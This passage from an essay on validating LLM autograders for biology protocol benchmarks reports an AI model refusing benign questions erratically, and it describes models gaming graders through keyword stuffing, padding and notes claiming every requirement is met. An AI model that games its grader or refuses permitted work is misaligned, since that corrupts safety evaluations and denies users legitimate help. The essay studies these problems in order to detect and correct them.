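This design makes the answers fairly easy to grade. If the plasmid protocol from the first section were a ProtocolQA question, the answer would have to explain why the final tube contains no DNA. The grader would only have to check whether the answer identifies the water wash as the cause, because the expert who introduced the mistake had already established that the protocol would fail. High agreement with experts on such questions would therefore be weak evidence that a model can grade whole protocols.

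A grader reading a long-form protocol has to find faults that nobody has pointed out, which is much closer to the task given to the models tested in BioLP-bench. LLM Stats lists one BioLP-bench result, 37 percent for xAI's Grok 4.1 Thinking. A grader with that success rate would miss most of the faults in long-form answers if they were equally hard to find, though newer models may do much better.

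Laurent and colleagues avoid using a model as judge where software can test a design. In fourteen of their tasks, the model must write a complete plan for joining pieces of DNA in a format that a program can simulate. For tasks on copying DNA, another program simulates the reaction with the primers (short starter sequences) that the model chose. These programs test whether a design would work, rather than whether it resembles an expert's answer. However, they only cover steps that follow known rules, so a simulation of DNA sequences would not reveal that someone had washed a column with the wrong liquid.

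*BenchBench-Protocol* (Sivakumar, Singhal and colleagues, 2026), from the laboratory-software company Benchling, tests models on more varied protocol work. Its 149 harmless tasks were built from changes that scientists had made to published protocols. At least two scientists with PhDs reviewed each task and its rubric. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra graded the answers, scoring each rubric item 0, 1 or 2.

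To check the grader, Sivakumar and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 regrade the answers to 20 tasks. Its scores matched the original grader's 81.2 percent of the time and almost never differed by more than one level, so the scores don't depend heavily on which of the two models does the grading. But both models could make the same mistakes, so this check doesn't show that either would agree with a biologist.

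Sivakumar and colleagues also report no significant scoring differences between the two graders, but their table contradicts this. Claude scored all nine models higher than the other grader did, by an average of 0.057 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the 95 percent interval for each model's difference excludes zero. The difference was smallest for GLM 5.2, at 0.025, and largest for Claude's own answers, at 0.106. Changing the grader hardly affects the ranking, since only two pairs of neighbors in the lower half swap places, but it could matter a great deal for a fixed threshold. Claude's answers average 0.55 with one grader and 0.66 with the other, so they would fall on opposite sides of a threshold of 0.6.

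*LifeSciBench* comes closer to a proper validation. Independent experts used the automated grader's rubrics to score a sample of answers, chosen to cover different kinds of task, and the researchers compared the two sets of scores. The paper lists correlation, mean absolute error and pass/fail agreement as its measures but gives no values for them.

Those values would be especially useful because the rubrics contain very different kinds of items. One item awards points for the exact four-letter end of a DNA fragment, which a grader can check by comparing letters. Another asks whether the answer accepts a set of brain-tissue markers for broad use "only with caveats", so the grader has to decide what counts as a caveat. Separate agreement figures for the two kinds would show whether the grader grades one better than the other.

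### Medicine

The largest comparison with experts comes from HealthBench, OpenAI's 2025 test of how models respond in medical conversations. OpenAI released a set of physicians' verdicts for checking graders. The set covers 3,671 conversations and 29,511 decisions about whether a response meets a single rubric item. Two to five physicians gave a verdict on each decision.

GPT-4.1 was HealthBench's original grader. *MeditronFO* (2026), which describes a method for building medical language models, reports a test of a newer grader, Gemma-4-31B. The test compares the grader's verdict with each physician's, and each physician's verdict with those of the other physicians who judged the same item. It measures agreement with macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for "met" and "not met", so a grader can't score well by always giving the more common verdict.

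Gemma scored 0.698, with a 95 percent interval of 0.692 to 0.705, and the physicians scored 0.672. If the two verdicts were equally common and errors equally frequent in both directions, these scores would correspond to about 70 and 67 percent agreement. So the model agreed with individual physicians slightly better than they agreed with each other, which is good evidence that it can replace one physician for this kind of item. But the physicians' score is low for yes-or-no decisions about single requirements, so many of the items must have required judgment.

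Two reasonable graders can produce different benchmark scores. *MeditronFO* compares the scores Gemma gave OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b with those OpenAI published using GPT-4.1 as the grader. Gemma's scores were 6.9 percentage points higher on the full benchmark and 11.6 points higher on its hard section, but 6.4 points lower on its consensus section. Some of the difference could come from how each team ran the model. Because Gemma's scores were higher on one section and lower on another, no single correction could bring the two sets into line, so *MeditronFO* compares models only when the same grader has scored them.

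The comparison with physicians covers only consensus criteria, so it can't show which grader is more accurate on the other items, where Gemma appears to be more lenient. A biosecurity developer could run into the same problem by validating an autograder on a few general items, such as whether an answer lists its materials, and then using it on items specific to each protocol.

Model judges have done less well when specialists chose between whole responses. *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach* (Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues, 2025) compared model judges with registered dietitians and clinical psychologists, who chose between pairs of responses in their own fields. The model judges matched the specialists' overall preferences 68 percent of the time in dietetics and 64 percent in mental health, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing. Agreement also varied with the aspect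 of the response being judged, and the paper recommends keeping experts involved.

The judge models in that study are now old, so newer ones might agree with specialists more often. The figures also can't be compared directly with Gemma's, because two good specialists choosing between diet plans may weigh accuracy and tone differently, while a rubric item usually specifies what to look for.

### AI research

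*PaperBench* (2025), from OpenAI, tests whether AI agents can reproduce the results of AI research papers. Its rubrics divide each paper into many small requirements, and a judge decides whether the agent's work meets each one. To test possible judges, the PaperBench team graded partial replications of five papers by hand and compared five OpenAI models' grades with their own.

The team chose o3-mini as the most cost-effective judge, with an F1 score of 0.83 at $66 per paper. This is a respectable score for long, technical submissions, and the method, like a biosecurity autograder, breaks a large piece of work into small items. But five papers are a small sample, however many requirements they contain. The test also treats the hand grades as correct, so the model loses credit for a correct grade wherever the human grader made a mistake.

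Code is also easier to check than a laboratory protocol. The judge can look for a particular function or setting in the files, and a developer can run the program. A written protocol often leaves out details that determine whether it works, and running it requires a laboratory.

Research proposals are harder to judge than finished work, because nobody yet knows how the research will turn out. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether models can tell which of two AI safety proposals experienced researchers would prefer. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. Four researchers independently scored the proposals in each group from 1 to 5, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

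The researchers often disagreed, and their estimated agreement before the discussions was 53 percent. It rose to 68 percent when Baig and colleagues used scores from after the discussions and kept only preferences that researchers held with strong confidence. Some of the original disagreements were about whether a technique would work, and others arose because someone had misread the proposal.

For the final benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept only pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points. This left 92 pairs, with estimated human agreement of 77 percent. The estimate often relies on comparing one person's score for the first proposal with another person's score for the second, so differences in how strictly people score probably lower it. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83 percent. Both figures apply to pairs with a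 clear favorite and would be lower for a random pair of proposals.

The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers' preference on 60 percent of pairs. With only 92 pairs, the 95 percent interval runs from about 50 to 69 percent, so the result is barely distinguishable from guessing, and it is well below both estimates of human agreement. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, both strong on other tests, were near chance.

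Fable 5 did better, at 69 percent, on 74 pairs in which the proposals answered different research questions. If those pairs are among the 92, it was right on only about four of the other 18, in which both proposals answered the same question. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that models comparing proposals for the same question give too much weight to how well each one answers it. Researchers may care more about whether the project is worth doing.

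A commenter on the *TASTE* post on the forum LessWrong objected that neither the researchers nor Fable 5 had enough time. The commenter estimated that the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including the discussion, and that Fable 5 used few tokens and had no web search. This is a fair criticism of the test as a measure of models' best performance. More time might also have changed the researchers' preferences, so it isn't clear whether the gap would shrink.

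Baig and colleagues found that almost all the models they tested scored within two standard deviations of chance. They think future models could close the gap with researchers, but their results give a developer no reason to assume that a model that does well on other tests will also judge research plans well.

### Are concrete requirements easier to grade?

These results are hard to compare directly because an F1 score of 0.83 and an agreement rate of 60 percent measure different things, and the studies used different models, subjects and ways of choosing examples. Taken at face value, the PaperBench judge, which checks narrow requirements, has the highest score, and the models that choose between research proposals have the lowest. HealthBench and the study of dietitians and psychologists fall in between.

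Comparing models with people on the same task is more informative. On HealthBench's rubric items, Gemma was 0.026 above the physicians. On research proposals, Fable 5 was 17 percentage points below the researchers. These results also fit the pattern, but they come from only two studies, and the difference in format, rubric items versus pairs of whole proposals, could alone explain much of the difference in results.

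HealthBench is also an imperfect example of grading concrete facts, because physicians would presumably have agreed with each other far more often if its items were as clear as "mentions an ethanol buffer". The model's success on HealthBench suggests that it can match experts on some items that need judgment, at least where the experts are inconsistent.

The research proposals are an imperfect stand-in for laboratory plans, because whether a safety project is worth doing depends partly on values and on guesses about the future. A protocol question such as whether a water wash removes DNA from a column has a definite answer, which biologists know and a model may have read many times. An autograder could therefore be much better at judging protocols than at judging research proposals. It could also be worse at judging protocols than its HealthBench result suggests, because a protocol can fail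 at a step that no rubric item mentions.

The best evidence for the pattern comes from studies that compare different kinds of grading within one field. The physics study by Yeadon and colleagues, described in the previous section, and the UK institute's petunia task, where the autograder and the experts interpreted one requirement differently, both support it. Neither measures how well a model can assess whether a complete protocol would work.

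A direct test would use one set of harmless protocols and two kinds of rubric item. Some items would ask whether the protocol includes a particular detail, such as the type of buffer. Others would ask whether a step would achieve its purpose as written. At least two biologists and the autograder would score every item. For each kind of item, the researchers would compare how often the autograder agreed with the biologists to how often the biologists agreed with each other. If the autograder agreed with the biologists on 90 percent of the first kind and 80 percent of the second, the study would need about 200 independent judgments of each kind to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. It would need more if many items came from the same protocols.

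*LifeSciBench* may already have suitable data. Its rubrics contain more than 19,000 items, and experts have rescored some of the answers. Sorting those scores by kind of item would cost far less than a new study and would provide the first good evidence from biology on this question.

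## Errors that autograders miss or introduce

A protocol can contain every step its rubric lists and still fail in the laboratory. The faults that cause this are called feasibility errors, and an autograder's score can differ most from an expert's opinion on them. Autograders also introduce errors, for example by rejecting sound methods that the rubric omits or by favoring long answers. Overall agreement can be high despite these errors, so developers need a specific test for each.

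### One fault among 20 items

Suppose a question asks how to grow baker's yeast overnight in a flask of broth. The rubric has 20 items worth one point each, including sterilizing the broth, cooling it, adding the yeast and shaking the flask. A model's protocol gets 19 right but says to add the yeast when the broth has cooled to 65 °C. Baker's yeast grows best at around 30 °C and dies within minutes at 65 °C. An autograder that notices the mistake takes off one point and gives the protocol 95 percent. An expert judging whether the protocol works would fail it, because nothing will grow.

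The autograder has applied the rubric correctly here, but the rubric adds up points for individual steps, while the protocol works only if every essential step does. If a model gets each of 20 essential steps right 95 percent of the time, its average score is 95 percent. But if its mistakes are independent, only 0.95²⁰, or 36 percent, of its protocols contain no fatal mistake. That share is higher if the mistakes cluster in a few protocols.

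Single faults lower the score even less on longer rubrics. OpenAI's *Introducing LifeSciBench* reports an average of 25 rubric items per task. OpenAI notes that an answer can reach the right conclusion and still be incomplete because it overlooks a key limitation of a laboratory test. If all 25 items had equal weight, that answer would lose 4 percent of the available points for the omission.

The UK institute's levels stop at the first failed requirement, so points earned elsewhere can't make up for a fatal fault. But this only helps if the grader notices the fault, and an autograder might well give the yeast protocol all 20 points.

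### Why a fatal fault gets full marks

Autograders sometimes miss an error because the rubric has no item for it. If the item is "cools the broth before adding the yeast", an answer that cools it to 65 °C gets the point, even though that is hot enough to kill the yeast. Dev and colleagues told their nonexpert graders to enter "a score of 0 or 1 for the presence of each item" in the biology answers. People who know little biology can do this fairly well, which may be why one of the three nonexperts seems to have been about as accurate as GPT-4.1. A good result on such a rubric is therefore weak evidence that a grader can recognize a protocol that won't work.

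The remedy is to write items as conditions, such as "cools the broth to between 25 and 35 °C", and to mark the ones that are fatal if missed. A biologist can look for gaps by taking a perfect answer and breaking it in as many ways as possible. Any break that loses no points needs a new or stricter item. It also helps to add a general item for which the grader considers what a person following the protocol exactly would find in the flask the next morning. This can catch faults that nobody listed, including steps in the wrong order, which Persaud and colleagues named as a problem for rubric design.

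How well a grader applies a general item depends on its practical knowledge. Most current models probably know that 65 °C kills yeast, but many laboratory procedures depend on details that people learn at the bench and seldom write down, so models have had little text to learn them from. *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock, Mak and colleagues, 2026) uses "tacit knowledge" as an umbrella term for the know-how that an experiment needs to succeed.

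Specialists also notice what an answer leaves out. In bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026), a researcher's blog post, the molecular biologist Joshua Quick marked several models' reports on a method for removing human cells from clinical samples. He gave Claude Opus 5's report 75 percent, partly because it didn't point out inconsistencies in one of its sources. A grader can't penalize that omission unless it has information about the inconsistencies or access to the source.

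Developers can put knowledge the autograder lacks into the rubric or a reference answer, or use software to check the parts that follow known rules. If none of these is possible, an expert has to grade the item.

Fluent detail can also mislead a grader that has the necessary knowledge. The yeast protocol might say to add the yeast at 65 °C "because the extra warmth shortens the delay before growth begins". This sounds like advice from someone who has done the experiment, and yeast does have a delay before it starts to grow. Dubois and colleagues cite studies in which model graders favored certain writing styles, answer structures or keywords, but those studies don't show how often good prose hides a fatal fault in a protocol. One remedy is to remove the explanations and grade only the instructions. Another is to make the grader predict the result of each step and name the most serious fault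 before scoring.

A developer can identify the problem by first asking the autograder, without showing it the protocol, whether baker's yeast survives in broth at 65 °C. If it answers yes, it lacks the relevant knowledge. If it answers no, the developer can add the correct temperature range to the rubric item and grade the protocol again. If the autograder no longer awards the point, the old wording was at fault. If it still does, the developer can remove the sentence about extra warmth and check whether the score changes.

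### Faults that people can correct

Some errors that look serious matter little in practice because the person doing the work notices them immediately and fixes them. *ABC-Bench* (2026) tested whether a language model could write a script to make a laboratory robot join pieces of DNA. The first drafts often contained errors that stopped the script from running, such as the wrong name for a brand of plastic plate. The model consistently corrected these after seeing the error message once. The robot then completed the procedure in all three experiments, and sequencing confirmed that the DNA was correct.

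The success rate in the laboratory was higher than in the benchmark's simulations. *ABC-Bench* suggests that the model did not always check its work thoroughly in the simulator, while in the laboratory the researchers kept running the script until no such errors remained. Three experiments are too few to estimate a success rate, but they show that a grader who failed the first draft for a wrong plate name would have judged the draft correctly while underestimating what the model could help someone achieve.

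Rubrics should therefore treat a fault that produces an error message differently from one that stays hidden until the end. A user of the yeast protocol gets no warning and loses a day before finding out that something went wrong. Even then, the user may not know which of the 20 steps caused the problem.

### Wrong advice in a laboratory trial

A 2025 trial produced real examples of plausible advice that could not work. Over eight weeks, the research group Active Site had 153 people with minimal laboratory experience try tasks that model work with viruses. Some could use language models, and the rest had only the internet. The groups' overall success rates did not differ significantly. Some commentators concluded that novices failed because they lacked hands-on skill, which no chatbot can supply.

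*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and colleagues, 2026), a joint analysis by SecureBio and RAND, examined that conclusion by looking closely at a task in which participants had to build two small rings of DNA. Before starting the lab work, they had to choose the right pieces from a bank of 17 and the right method for joining them. This step is purely computational, so a language model should have been able to help.

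In the original analysis, 60 participants with access to language models requested materials, and 56 of them counted as having requested the right ones. Only 12 built the correct DNA, so most seemed to have failed in the lab work. But many of the 56 had requested wrong pieces along with the right ones. Rodriguez and colleagues read the laboratory notebooks and found that 33 participants had used the right pieces in their last attempt, and 29 of those had also used the right method.

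The original count identified only four of the 31 participants whose final attempt could not have worked, because it checked whether the right materials were present but not whether the participant had chosen them over the wrong ones. A rubric can give a bad protocol full marks for the same reason. Correcting the count raises the success rate at the bench from 21 percent (12 of 56) to 41 percent (12 of 29). Rodriguez and colleagues call the second figure an upper estimate, since nobody knows how the other participants would have done with a workable plan.

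The DNA sequences determine which pieces fit together, so the analysis could check participants' choices against a definite answer. The notebooks recorded what participants did, but they can't establish on their own that a chatbot caused a mistake, since the participant may have ignored good advice. Rodriguez and colleagues therefore also analyzed the conversations, and found that the models frequently gave incorrect advice, including the wrong pieces and the wrong joining method. They found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes.

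Advice like this is hard to fault from the text alone. It can recommend pieces that are in the bank and an established method for joining DNA, in the same format as a correct answer. It would get full marks on a rubric item such as "selects pieces and names a joining method". A person or program has to compare the recommendation with the sequences to tell that it won't work.

### The planted-error test

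Developers can measure how often an autograder misses such faults by planting some. A planted-error test might start with 60 harmless protocols that biologists have confirmed as sound. A biologist who will not grade them picks 30 at random and adds one fatal fault to each, leaving the other 30 as controls. The expert panel and the autograder then look for fatal faults in all 60 without being told how many there are.

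| Invented results | Experts | Autograder |
|---|---|---|
| Faults caught, out of 30 | 27 (90%) | 15 (50%) |
| False alarms, out of 30 controls | 2 (7%) | 3 (10%) |

The controls are essential because a grader that flagged every protocol would catch all 30 faults. Here the autograder rarely raises false alarms, but it misses half of the faults. With only 30 faulty protocols, the 95 percent interval for its catch rate is about 33 to 67 percent, compared with 74 to 97 percent for the experts, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

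Comparing the results fault by fault is also useful. Suppose the experts caught 13 faults that the autograder missed, the autograder caught one that the experts missed, and both missed two others. If the experts and the autograder were equally good, a split as uneven as 13 to 1 would occur only about 0.2 percent of the time. Adding the autograder to the panel would have raised the number of faults caught from 27 to 28.

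An autograder that misses half of all fatal faults can still look nearly perfect on average agreement. If the experts and the autograder use a 20-item rubric, take off one point for each fault they find, and agree on everything else, their scores differ by one point on 19 of the 60 protocols: the 14 faulty ones that only one of them flagged and the five controls with a false alarm (assuming none got one from both). The normalized mean absolute error is then 19/60/20, or 0.016, and the signed bias is less than 0.2 points. For comparison, GPT-4.1's error on RAND's biology answers was 0.120.

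If the experts give zero to any protocol they think will fail, while the autograder still takes off one point, the normalized error becomes about 0.48, even though each still identifies the same faults as before. So before trusting a low error, a reader needs to know whether the experts were judging if each protocol would work or only counting rubric items.

Pass or fail verdicts can also hide the problem, because ordinary samples contain fewer fatal faults than this test does. In a set of 200 protocols with 20 fatal faults, this autograder would miss ten of them and raise 18 false alarms. Its verdicts would be right 86 percent of the time, compared with 90 percent for a grader that passed everything.

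The biologist should plant faults that resemble real model mistakes, which experts can collect from earlier answers. A second biologist should confirm that each fault is fatal, and the edited text should read as smoothly as the original, or the graders may notice the edit instead of the fault. The grader should get credit only if it names the planted fault, since it may flag a faulty protocol for an irrelevant reason. If experts flag a control, the developer should check whether the original protocol was sound.

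The test should cover several kinds of fault. An autograder might catch eight of ten wrong values, five of ten steps in the wrong order, and two of ten missing steps. Missing steps are probably the hardest to notice because there is no incorrect sentence to flag. Ten faults of each kind are enough to detect a difference this large, but not a small one.

The newer version of ProtocolQA, in which experts deliberately put errors into protocols, could supply faults for testing a grader. However, the grader may have seen the published protocols in training, and it may catch faults invented by humans more easily than those that models commonly make. If the grader and the model under test share a misconception, the grader will miss the faults that occur most often. The test should therefore include some real faults that experts found in models' answers.

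### Correct answers that the rubric did not foresee

Autograders can also fail protocols that would work. In the plasmid example from the first section, the rubric gives two of its ten points for binding the DNA to a column and washing it. A protocol that skips the column and separates the DNA with alcohol can work just as well, but a grader that applies the rubric literally would take off those two points. On the version of the rubric with levels, the protocol would score only 5 out of 10.

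Autograders are more likely to miss valid answers that their rubrics don't cover as models get better at finding new methods. In OpenAI's *Accelerating biological research in the wet lab*, OpenAI and the biosecurity start-up Red Queen Bio had GPT-5 improve a protocol for cloning DNA over several rounds of real experiments. GPT-5 introduced a novel mechanism, and the researchers could tell it was useful because the experiments measured how efficiently the protocol worked. A rubric written beforehand from known methods would have had no points for this mechanism, and a strict autograder might have counted it as a mistake.

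To test for this, a developer can collect sound protocols that reach the same goal by different routes and compare their scores. An expert should also read a sample of the answers that the autograder failed, along with its reasons. If the reason is often that a listed step is missing, the rubric may be testing for one method instead of a result. The developer can then list the purpose of each step, such as "separates the plasmid from proteins", and give the column as one example. But looser wording also lets more bad answers through, so the developer needs to repeat the planted-error test after the change.

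### Long answers

Model graders often prefer longer answers regardless of quality, according to research from 2023 and 2024 that Dubois and colleagues cite. A rubric should reduce this preference, because it specifies what the grader should look for. But a rubric that gives points for including items and takes none off for errors can also reward length, because every extra paragraph is another chance to score. A model that adds a page of general precautions to its yeast protocol may gain three points without making the protocol any more likely to work.

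Comparing the autograder with experts won't reveal this advantage if the experts use the same rubric, since they will also give the extra page three points. The advantage could matter most in studies like that of Zhang and colleagues, where people with access to models wrote longer responses.

A padding test measures how padding affects grades. The developer adds true but irrelevant text to some answers, removes repetition from others, and grades both versions of each. If padding alone gains an answer a point, either the rubric or the grader has a weakness. If experts using the same rubric also give the extra point, the rubric needs a penalty for wrong or irrelevant material. If only the autograder gives it, the developer can change the autograder's prompt or have it grade condensed versions of all the answers.

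### Answers from the grader's own family

Dubois and colleagues also cite studies from 2024 in which models gave higher scores to their own answers. In Benchling's 2026 protocol benchmark, Claude Opus 5 regraded answers that a GPT model had already graded, and it raised the scores of Claude's answers the most. Favoritism could explain this, but so could a GPT grader that was unusually strict with Claude's answers, or a style of answer that Claude interprets better. We can't tell which grader was more accurate without biologists' scores for the same answers.

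Developers running biosecurity evaluations are especially exposed to this bias because the helpful-only model they can most easily use as a grader is often their own. If it scores related models too high by the same amount every time, comparisons between successive versions of the developer's model are still fair, but comparisons with human experts or other companies' models are not.

The regression described earlier can detect favoritism if experts have scored answers from several model families. An easier check is to have an unrelated model rewrite the answers in a plain, uniform style and then grade them again. If answers from the autograder's own family lose more points than the others, and experts find that the rewriting preserved the content, the autograder was probably rewarding a familiar style. If the scores don't change, favoritism is still possible, because related models may also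 tend to make the same claims about biology.

### Answers from a stronger model

OpenAI graded o1's answers with the older o1-preview in 2024, and any developer that keeps one grader for several years will also end up grading newer models with an older one. A weaker model can often check a stronger one, because comparing a protocol with a good rubric is easier than writing the protocol. Checking becomes harder when the rubric leaves something for the grader to work out.

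In the trial's DNA task, models from mid-2025 frequently recommended the wrong pieces, while those from 2026 get more of this advice right. If a developer had one of the older models grade a newer model's advice without an answer key, it might mark a correct choice as wrong because it would have chosen differently, or approve a wrong choice that it would have made itself. With the right pieces listed in the rubric, even a weak grader could probably mark the advice correctly.

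To measure how much an autograder's own mistakes affect its grading, a developer can have it answer the questions itself and have experts mark its answers. The developer can then compare how often the autograder agrees with experts on rubric items it got right in its own answers and on those it got wrong. If it agrees with experts on 95 percent of the first group and 60 percent of the second, overall agreement is 88 percent on questions where it gets 80 percent of the items right. On harder questions where it gets half right, agreement falls to about 78 percent, although the grader and its prompt are the same.

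A developer can check for such a decline by calculating agreement separately for the best answers in the double-scored sample. If agreement is lowest for those answers, the developer should give the grader more reference material, use a different grader, or have experts grade the top answers.

### Refusals

A grader's refusals can be hard to predict, besides making capable models look weaker. In the comparison on bede.im, Claude Opus 5 and all the open-weight models answered the question about clinical samples, but the newer Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. The post also describes Claude's safeguards as erratic within a single release. In one week, Opus refused to explain what a *k*-mer (a short stretch of a DNA sequence) is, yet freely discussed the genomes of dangerous viruses.

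These are one researcher's experiences, and the models were answering questions rather than grading answers. But a grading prompt contains the same subject matter. A developer can compare the refusal rate for answers that experts rated highly with the rate for poor ones. Rerunning some refused calls shows whether the refusals are consistent. If they are erratic, repeating a call until it succeeds may recover the scores, but the developer should report how often this was necessary.

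### Updates to the grading model

The change from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 also shows how an update could break a grader that used to work. More often, an update will change the scores without any visible failure, and a newer model from the same company is not always a better grader. In the tests by Dev and colleagues, GPT-4.1 mini had a lower error than the older GPT-4o mini on the logs of DNA orders (0.041 versus 0.105). On school essays, however, GPT-4.1 had a higher error than GPT-4o (0.134 versus 0.119), although the uncertainty ranges for those last two figures overlap.

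Two autograders with errors of similar size can give different scores. On the biology answers, GPT-4o's normalized error was 0.131 and GPT-4.1's was 0.120. If one were always too lenient and the other always too harsh, their scores would differ by an average of 0.251, or about two and a half points on a ten-point scale. A developer who switched graders could mistake that difference for a change in the model being tested.

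The best protection against changes in the grader is to keep a fixed version for as long as possible. Outside testers who depend on a company's online service may not be able to do this, but they can keep a set of answers that experts have already scored and grade it again after every change to the model, the prompt or the provider's safeguards. If the score changes across 50 such answers have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the average change has a standard error of 1.5/√50, or 0.21 points, so the tester could detect an average shift of roughly 0.4 points. Individual scores also need checking, because increases and decreases can cancel out in the average.

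If the scores shift, the tester should regrade the old models' answers with the new grader before comparing old and new models. The tester can use the expert scores to check whether the new grader is more accurate, since the shift alone shows only that it is different.

### Answers shaped to please the grader

A model can earn points without improving its protocol if it learns what the autograder rewards. This is most likely when a developer uses the same autograder to train and test the model. Training favors whatever raises the score, including rubric keywords, confident explanations, or a list of every plausible option. The trial's original count shows that listing options can work well, because it marked participants correct if they requested several pieces of DNA and the right ones were among them. Those participants had no reason to game the count.

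Selecting the best of several answers has a similar effect even without training. Suppose the true quality of a model's answers and the autograder's errors are independent and normally distributed, each with a standard deviation of one point. If the developer generates 16 answers and keeps the one with the highest autograder score, that score will be about 2.5 points above the average, but the answer's true quality will be only about 1.25 points above it. The rest of the apparent gain comes from picking an answer that the autograder happened to overrate. Grading the chosen answer again with an independent grader gives a fairer result.

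An answer can also contain an open attempt to influence the grader, such as a note saying that it meets every requirement. Dev and colleagues list such adversarial attacks among the known weaknesses of model graders. Developers can test for this weakness by adding such a note to a poor protocol and checking whether its score rises. They can also test the grader with a list of the rubric's keywords and no workable procedure, which should score close to zero.

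For a model trained with an autograder, the most informative check is to have experts score samples from several stages of training. If the autograder's average score rises from 5 to 8 while the experts' average rises from 5 to 6, two points of the autograder's three-point increase come from features that raise its scores but not the experts'. The experts should judge whether each protocol would work, because a rubric that checks only whether certain items are present could reward the same keywords and lists even when a person applies it.

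## Using scores from an imperfect autograder

Every autograder makes some of the errors described in the previous section. Its scores can still inform a safety decision if the developer knows how large the errors are and in which direction they go. The developer can learn this by having experts score a sample of the answers, and can then correct the autograder's average. However, the correction depends heavily on which answers the experts scored, and this method saves less of their time than the low price of autograding suggests.

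### What a wrong score costs

A strict autograder can lead a developer to release a dangerous model without the safeguards it needs. A lenient one can raise a false alarm, which can lead to unnecessary safeguards that inconvenience legitimate users. The blogger thezvi writes in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that a "(sometimes comically) broad range of biological questions" caused Fable 5 to hand the user over to an older model.

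Some developers accept more false alarms to avoid missing a real danger. Anthropic switched on stricter protections for Claude Opus 4 because its evaluations could no longer rule out that the model would help people with basic scientific training to develop weapons. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, explained in TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* that the company was not certain the model posed a severe risk. Under such a policy, a strict autograder is more dangerous than a lenient one, because its scores can lead the developer to rule out a risk that exists. But if a very lenient autograder puts every new model over the risk threshold, its scores no longer help the developer tell which models need more protection.

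An autograder's error matters more when a model's correct score is close to the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.60 and the autograder scores every model 0.05 too low. A model whose correct score is 0.30 gets 0.25, which doesn't change the decision. A model whose correct score is 0.62 gets 0.57 and is wrongly placed below the threshold.

Scores do sometimes fall close to a threshold. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.604 on a set of AI research tasks, and Anthropic had set 0.6 as the score below which it could rule out a dangerous level of ability. Grading that was 0.005 lower would have put the model below that threshold. Most of the scoring on those tasks was objective, which is rarely true of long-form biology answers. Anthropic has since put less emphasis on such yes-or-no thresholds, according to *Section 2*, an unofficial summary of its 2026 policy. But its overall judgments have also become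 harder. It concluded that Claude Mythos 5 could not replace the rare experts needed for novel weapons, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models".

### Correcting a pass rate

Suppose an autograder passes 60 percent of a model's answers. On a double-scored sample, it passed 90 percent of the answers that the experts considered good and failed 70 percent of the bad ones, so it passes 30 percent of bad answers. If *t* is the true pass rate:

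observed pass rate = 0.9*t* + 0.3(1 − *t*)

With an observed rate of 0.6, *t* is (0.6 − 0.3)/(0.9 − 0.3), or 0.5, so 50 of every 100 answers are good. The autograder passes 45 of the good answers and 15 of the 50 bad ones, 60 in total. Epidemiologists have long used this formula, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show that the bias of a grader with the same error rates changes direction depending on the true pass rate. The observed rate is too high when the true rate is below 75 percent and too low when it is above. A model with a true rate of 10 percent appears to score 36 percent, while one with a true rate of 90 percent appears to score 84 percent. Even if the error rates don't change, a developer who found the autograder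 lenient on last year's models can't assume that it will err on the safe side by overstating this year's scores.

The correction removes the bias but magnifies random error, because it divides by the gap between the two passing rates (here 0.6). With 400 autograded answers and a double-scored sample of 50 good and 50 bad answers, the 95 percent margin is about 15 percentage points either way. If those 100 double-scored answers were a random sample of the model's answers, the experts' pass rate would have a margin of 10 points, so the developer would do better to use that rate and ignore the autograder.

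Autograders are often too inaccurate to improve on human labels alone. Lee and colleagues tried seven models as graders on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two chatbot responses. None was accurate enough for its corrected verdicts to be more precise than the human labels alone. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, another benchmark. By their formula, a grader that is equally accurate on good and bad answers has to be right at least 85 percent of the time to improve precision, even in the most favorable case, when the true pass rate is 50 percent.

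### Correcting an average score

Graders of long-form answers often give scores instead of verdicts. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that corrects the average score by subtracting the autograder's average error. Suppose an autograder's scores for 400 answers average 0.62 on a scale from 0 to 1. On 50 separate answers that experts also scored, the autograder's scores are 0.08 higher than the experts' on average. The corrected estimate is 0.62 − 0.08 = 0.54.

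The estimate has two sources of random error: the choice of the 50 answers and the choice of the 400. If the scores have a standard deviation of 0.25 and the differences between autograder and experts have one of 0.18, then:

95 percent margin = 1.96 × √(0.18²/50 + 0.25²/400) = 0.056

The 50 expert scores alone would give a margin of 1.96 × 0.25/√50, or 0.069. Without the autograder, the developer would need about 78 expert scores to get a margin of 0.056. If the threshold were 0.60, the raw average of 0.62 would raise a false alarm, but the corrected estimate would be below the threshold even at the top of its range, 0.596.

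Autograding more answers would help little, since even an unlimited number would only reduce the margin to 0.050. Doubling the double-scored sample to 100 answers would reduce it to 0.043.

If the autograder is erratic enough, the corrected estimate is less precise than the experts' scores alone. *PPI++* (2023) solves this problem by giving the autograder an adjustable weight, λ:

estimate = experts' average + λ × (autograder's average on the 400 answers − its average on the 50)

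Setting λ to 1 gives the original method, and setting it to 0 ignores the autograder. The best value of λ depends mainly on how closely the two sets of scores correlate. In the example, the best λ is about 0.66, which reduces the margin from 0.056 to 0.050.

These methods also work for pass-or-fail verdicts. The table compares them for the autograder that passes 90 percent of good answers and 30 percent of bad ones, when the true pass rate is 50 percent. Experts score 100 randomly chosen answers, and the autograder scores those and 400 others.

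| Method | 95 percent margin |
|---|---|
| Correction from error rates | 15 points |
| Experts' scores alone | 10 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | 10 points |
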